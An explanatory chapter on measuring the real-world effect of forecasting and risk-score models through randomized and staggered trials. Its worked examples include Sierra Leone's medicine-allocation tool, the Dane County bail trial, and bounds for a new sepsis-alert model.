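Keeping a log may change officers' decisions, and the log can't show this because it doesn't contain the forecasts they would have made without it. To find out, a ministry could choose half of its districts at random to keep a log for a year, then compare how many patients went without the drug in each half. If the districts with logs did better, the ministry should extend the logs to the rest and judge the model against officers who keep them.

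## Trials in which some decision-makers get the model

The same design can test the model itself. The ministry picks half its districts at random, gives the model to the officers there, and has officers in the other districts continue without it. After a year, the model's added value is the difference in average loss between the two halves.

Researchers don't need to find out what the officers without the model expected. Those officers load their trucks as usual, and if they guess badly, more patients go without the drug. The comparison therefore works even for an officer who has never put a forecast into words. The two halves no longer face the same cases, but random assignment makes the halves alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured.

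### What a trial costs

Random choice still leaves chance differences between the halves, and the trial has to be large enough to outweigh them. Suppose the share of patients who go without the drug has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between districts, and the model would lower that share by 3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this, the ministry needs roughly

> districts in each half = 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

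which is 178. With only eight districts in each half, it could reliably detect only a drop of about 14 points. Measuring each district's change since the previous year usually helps, because some districts are always worse supplied than others. If those changes have a standard deviation of 4 points, 29 districts in each half are enough.

Randomising single cases instead of districts gives the trial more units to compare. But the same decision-maker then works both with and without the model, and may apply what she learned from it to cases where she can't see it. That would make the model's effect look smaller than it is.

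Many governments will not withhold a model they believe in from half the country. They can instead stagger the roll-out, so that every district gets the model but at different dates, and the districts still waiting serve as the comparison group. Ideally, a lottery sets the order. The comparison ends when the last district starts, so slow effects are hard to measure.

Trials also take time. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarised the final results of the Dane County bail trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, more than six years after the trial began. The main result of a trial is an average difference, so if fewer patients go without the drug, the ministry still doesn't know which forecasts improved. It also doesn't know whether officers took more care because they were being studied.

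### How Sierra Leone allocated medicines

A staggered roll-out in Sierra Leone, which researchers reported in *Nature* in 2026, tested a forecasting model on much the same problem as the health officer's. The country gives free medicines to pregnant women and children under five. Every quarter, its National Medical Supplies Agency divides 70 to 100 products among more than 1,000 health facilities in 16 districts. Bastani, Bastani and Chung (2024), three of the researchers, describe the earlier process in *Optimizing Health Supply Chains in LMICs with Machine Learning*:

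1. Each district requests a quantity of each product, typically based on its average demand over three months.
2. The agency divides the national stock among district medical stores, district hospitals and the hospitals of the Western Area.
3. It sets each district's share, considering the product, the district's population and its request. If the medical stores get 70% of the stock and one district's share is 10%, that district's store receives 7% of the stock.
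4. The district divides its delivery among local clinics.

The agency did this with a complex Excel tool, which a non-profit organisation helped it to run. The tool estimated demand from past consumption and population. Forecasts from consumption usually correct for the time a clinic had nothing to hand out:

> monthly demand = total consumption / (months covered − months out of stock)

A clinic that hands out 60 doses in a quarter but has none for one of the three months needs 30 a month. Without a correction for the month out of stock, the estimate would be 20, and the next shipment would be too small again. The correction requires good records, but about 40% of the monthly consumption figures were missing, and staff sometimes had to work from the previous quarter's requests. Donors supplied 70% to 80% of the medicines, in amounts that varied enormously. In the first quarter of 2022, the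 facilities went without 42% of what they needed.

### How the new tool forecasts and allocates

Each clinic's history is too short to forecast from alone, so the new tool trains one model on all facilities and products together. A seasonal pattern in well-documented clinics can then inform the forecast for a clinic with gaps in its records. This could favour the clinics with the best data, which are often the better-supplied ones. To counter that, the researchers steadied the forecasts where records are thin by adding an estimate of each clinic's needs, based on the number of women and children living within reach. They worked this out from census data, travel times and satellite images of vegetation, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site.

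The training also accounts for how the forecasts will be used. An error in forecasting demand matters most at a clinic that is about to run out. In an early version of the model, Chung and colleagues weighted each past case by how much an error there would affect the allocation, and trained the model to be most accurate on the cases with the largest weights.

That version was a random forest, a collection of many decision trees. Each tree's forecast served as one possible future, and an optimiser then chose the allocation with the smallest average shortage across those futures:

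> shortage in one future = sum over clinics of max(demand − allocation, 0)
>
> total allocation ≤ stock available

In a replay of one month, this left 1.3% of demand unmet across eight medicines, against 15% for the Excel tool. Two smaller checks found 13% unmet at ten facilities with large allocations and 11% at ten with small ones, so 1.3% is unlikely to be typical. The records also leave out demand that exceeded a clinic's stock, which is the demand that matters most here. The roll-out was a better test because the medicines reached real clinics.

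### Synthetic difference-in-differences

The researchers began with a pilot in five districts. Comparing these directly with the other districts would be misleading if the pilot districts were already better supplied or improving faster. Synthetic difference-in-differences addresses this by building a comparison group from the other districts. The invented figures below show average consumption per facility, with the tool introduced in the fourth quarter.

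| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with the tool | 80 | 90 | 100 | 112 |
| District A, without it | 80 | 95 | 110 | 110 |
| District B, without it | 120 | 115 | 110 | 110 |
| Three parts A to one part B | 90 | 100 | 110 | 110 |

1. Weight the districts without the tool so that their average ran parallel to the tool districts beforehand. Three parts A to one part B stays exactly 10 above them.
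2. Weight the earlier quarters so that, in the districts without the tool, they resemble the later period. A and B are level in the third and fourth quarters but not before, so all the weight goes to the third.
3. Subtract the comparison group's change from the tool districts' change: (112 − 100) − (110 − 110) = 12. Without the tool, consumption would have been 100, so the tool raised it by 12%.
4. In a staggered roll-out, repeat this for each group of districts that starts later, and average the results.
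5. To see what chance could produce, pretend that some districts without the tool had received it, and check how often an equally large "effect" appears.

Ordinary difference-in-differences weights all districts and quarters equally. It would subtract the comparison districts' rise of 5 (from 105 to 110) from the tool districts' rise of 22 (from 90 to 112) and put the effect at 17, which would include growth that was already under way. Neither method can correct for another change in the tool districts that coincides with the tool's arrival, such as a new road.

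### What the 19% rise means

According to the abstract published with *Data from: Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning* (2026), consumption of the allocated products rose 19% in the districts with the tool. Penn Today reports a 32% rise for facilities that serve poorer and more remote populations. The government has since extended the tool nationwide, and the servers cost $30 a month.

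Consumption, the amount facilities hand out, is a reasonable stand-in for access where shelves are often empty. If the facilities had been meeting 58% of need, as the country did in early 2022, a 19% rise would bring them to about 69%. But consumption can rise without more patients getting what they need, since staff may dispense more freely when stock is plentiful or keep fuller records after training. The national stock is also limited, so if the tool sent more to the first districts, the others may have received less, and the comparison would count their loss as part of the tool's benefit.

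Sixteen districts is also a very small sample. Facilities in one district share a store and a delivery date, so their results may be correlated. If that correlation is 0.1, the 65 or so facilities in a district provide about as much information as nine independent ones. One unusual district could also strongly affect the average. For example, four districts with a 10% rise and one with a 55% rise would average 19%.

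The estimate includes the effect of everything that came with the tool. Tsai-Hsuan Chung, the study's first author, spent weeks training officials in person, and the web application looked much like their old spreadsheet. In Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the Paper*, the researchers say that fitting the system into the government's routine was harder than designing it. A larger country could measure the effect of each part separately by giving the parts to different groups of districts.

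| Group | Forecast | Allocation | Training and visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old method | Excel tool | No |
| 2 | Old method | Excel tool | Yes |
| 3 | Old method | Optimiser | Yes |
| 4 | Model | Optimiser | Yes |

The difference between groups 1 and 2 measures the effect of the attention, the difference between groups 2 and 3 measures the effect of the optimiser, and the difference between groups 3 and 4 measures the effect of the forecast. Sierra Leone would have had only four districts per group, but its data allow some cheaper checks. The data include control products, and if consumption of those had risen just as much, attention or better records would be the more likely explanation. They also include both the Excel tool's allocations and the model's, so a replay could compare the two. Separating these effects matters for a government that plans to copy only the forecasting model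 rather than the whole package.

### A risk score in bail hearings

Selective labels make it impossible to count the judges' mistakes in the Dane County trial, because nobody saw what people given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that randomisation still reveals whether the risk score changed the number of mistakes. Here are invented results for 1,000 cases in each group.

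| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, new crime | 180 | 170 |
| Released on a signature, no new crime | 570 | 575 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 255 |

Judges with the score made ten fewer releases that led to a crime than judges without it. The score was assigned to cases at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. The judges with the score released five more of these people, so they must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on five fewer. They therefore made 15 fewer mistakes, though the total number of mistakes in each group remains unknown.

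This assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. Danser and colleagues mention that prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the score too, so some defendants may have heard about it. It also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect a judge's decisions in others. The researchers used only first arrests to make that more plausible.

The actual counts from the interim data are as follows.

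| Formula's recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Signature | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature | 195 | 162 |
| Signature | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |

Judges imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases whether or not they saw the formula's recommendation, but seeing it influenced which defendants received cash bail. When the formula recommended cash bail, judges who saw the recommendation imposed it 52% of the time, compared with 43% for judges who didn't. But judges who saw the recommendations were not significantly more accurate.

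The researchers' bounds show that the formula alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges. Whether the formula is worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary cash bail is compared with releasing someone who then offends or misses court. For new crimes, the judges were clearly better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better. In the 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues put the threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The formula was not clearly better at any ratio they tried. They also tested Llama 3, a language model that is now well out of date, and found it harsher than the judges.

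The interim data cover about 40% of the trial's cases. Danser and colleagues report that in the full trial, 28% of people committed a new crime when the score was available and 27% when it was not. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly either. The score had some influence on decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the score was available and 58% when it was not.

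Danser and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The formula may be poor at telling risky people from safe ones, or bail may do little to deter anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could change the outcome only for those people. Comparing accuracy would not have revealed this possible limit, but the trial alone can't show which explanation is correct.

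### When people ignore, overrule or trust a model

Even a model that is more accurate than the experts may not improve their decisions. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases a model is right 80 times and an expert 70 times. Both are right in 60 cases and both are wrong in 10. They disagree in the other 30, and the model is right in 20 of those.

| What the expert does when they disagree | Right decisions |
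|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 70 |
| Overrules it in 15 of the 30 cases, at random | 75 |
| Always follows it | 80 |
| Overrules it only in the ten cases where it is wrong | 90 |

An expert who trusts the model completely loses the benefit of her own judgement in the ten cases where it was better. One who overrules the model in the wrong cases can do worse than if she had never seen it. Vaccaro's team found in their 2024 review that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. According to the abstract on The Living Library, the losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either, perhaps because people could tell when to disregard the AI.

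A trial should therefore log what people do with each recommendation.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and model version | Counting disagreements |
| Whether and when the expert opened it | Telling disagreement from neglect |
| Expert's own decision beforehand, in a random sample of cases | Seeing whether the model changed her mind |
| Final decision, with a reason for any override | Finding information the model lacks, such as a closed road |
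| Outcome, whether or not she followed the model | Scoring the overrides |

Asking the expert for a decision before she sees the model's recommendation may make her think harder, so this is best done only in a sample of cases. Comparing cases where she followed the model with cases where she overruled it is also misleading, because people tend to overrule models in unusual cases. The software should also compute recommendations for the group without the model, but keep them hidden, so that the ministry can compare similar cases in both groups.

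Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at cases where the bail formula recommended cash bail, and compared how often judges correctly released people when they saw the recommendation and when they didn't. They found no significant improvement, and concluded that judges did not necessarily overrule the formula in the right cases.

### Estimating a new model's effect from an old trial

By the time a trial ends, the developer has often replaced the model. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, propose a way to calculate the best and worst effects a new model could have, using a trial of an older one. The bounds for the bail formula describe a formula that decides alone, whereas these describe people who decide with a model's help. They rest on four assumptions:

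1. A model affects outcomes only through what it tells people in each case and through its general performance, which influences how far they trust it.
2. If two models give the same output for a patient, the better-performing model does not lead to a worse outcome.
3. When a model raises no alert, patients fare as they would without any model.
4. Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum, such as death and survival.

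Suppose a hospital trial compares care without a model to care with an old sepsis model that raises alerts for 200 of every 1,000 patients. A new, more accurate model would raise alerts for 150 of those 200 and for 50 patients who never had an alert in the trial.

| Patients | Survivors, no model | Survivors, old model | Survivors, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 with alerts from both models | 105 | 120 | 120 to 150 |
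| 50 with alerts from the old model only | 35 | 40 | 35 |
| 50 with alerts from the new model only | 45 | 45 | 0 to 50 |
| 750 with no alerts | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Total | 905 | 925 | 875 to 955 |

The range is too wide to show whether the new model helps. Most of the possible harm comes from the 50 patients whom it would flag for the first time, because the trial contains no evidence about alerts for them. Chen and Oberst suggest also assuming that alerts do no harm. Under that assumption, at least 45 of the 50 survive, and the range narrows to between 920 and 955. The new model would then be better than no model, but it might still be slightly worse than the old one.

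The second and third assumptions are doubtful where people trust a model too much. A wrong alert may do more harm if it comes from a model with an excellent record, because doctors are less likely to question it. They may also stop watching a patient for whom a trusted model has raised no alert. Chen and Oberst show how to check for such problems in a trial of two models that perform differently. If the assumptions hold, patients for whom both models raise an alert should do at least as well in the better model's group, and patients for whom neither does should do equally well in both groups. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models in one trial, which also leaves fewer patients for whom nobody has tried an alert.

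They also give a simulated example in which choosing the more accurate of two new models would be a mistake. From their figures, one model is correct for 62.5% of patients and the other for 47.5%, but survival is 48% with the first and 71% with the second. The more accurate model flags the most obviously ill patients, whom doctors are already watching, while the other flags patients who benefit much more from an alert.

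The method works better for alerts than for shipments. If a new model recommends sending the border clinic 170 courses of antibiotic, an old trial is unlikely to include a similar quarter in which the clinic received exactly 170. And when the truck carries only 600 courses, sending more to the border clinic leaves fewer for the others, so each clinic's outcome also depends on what the model recommends for the rest.
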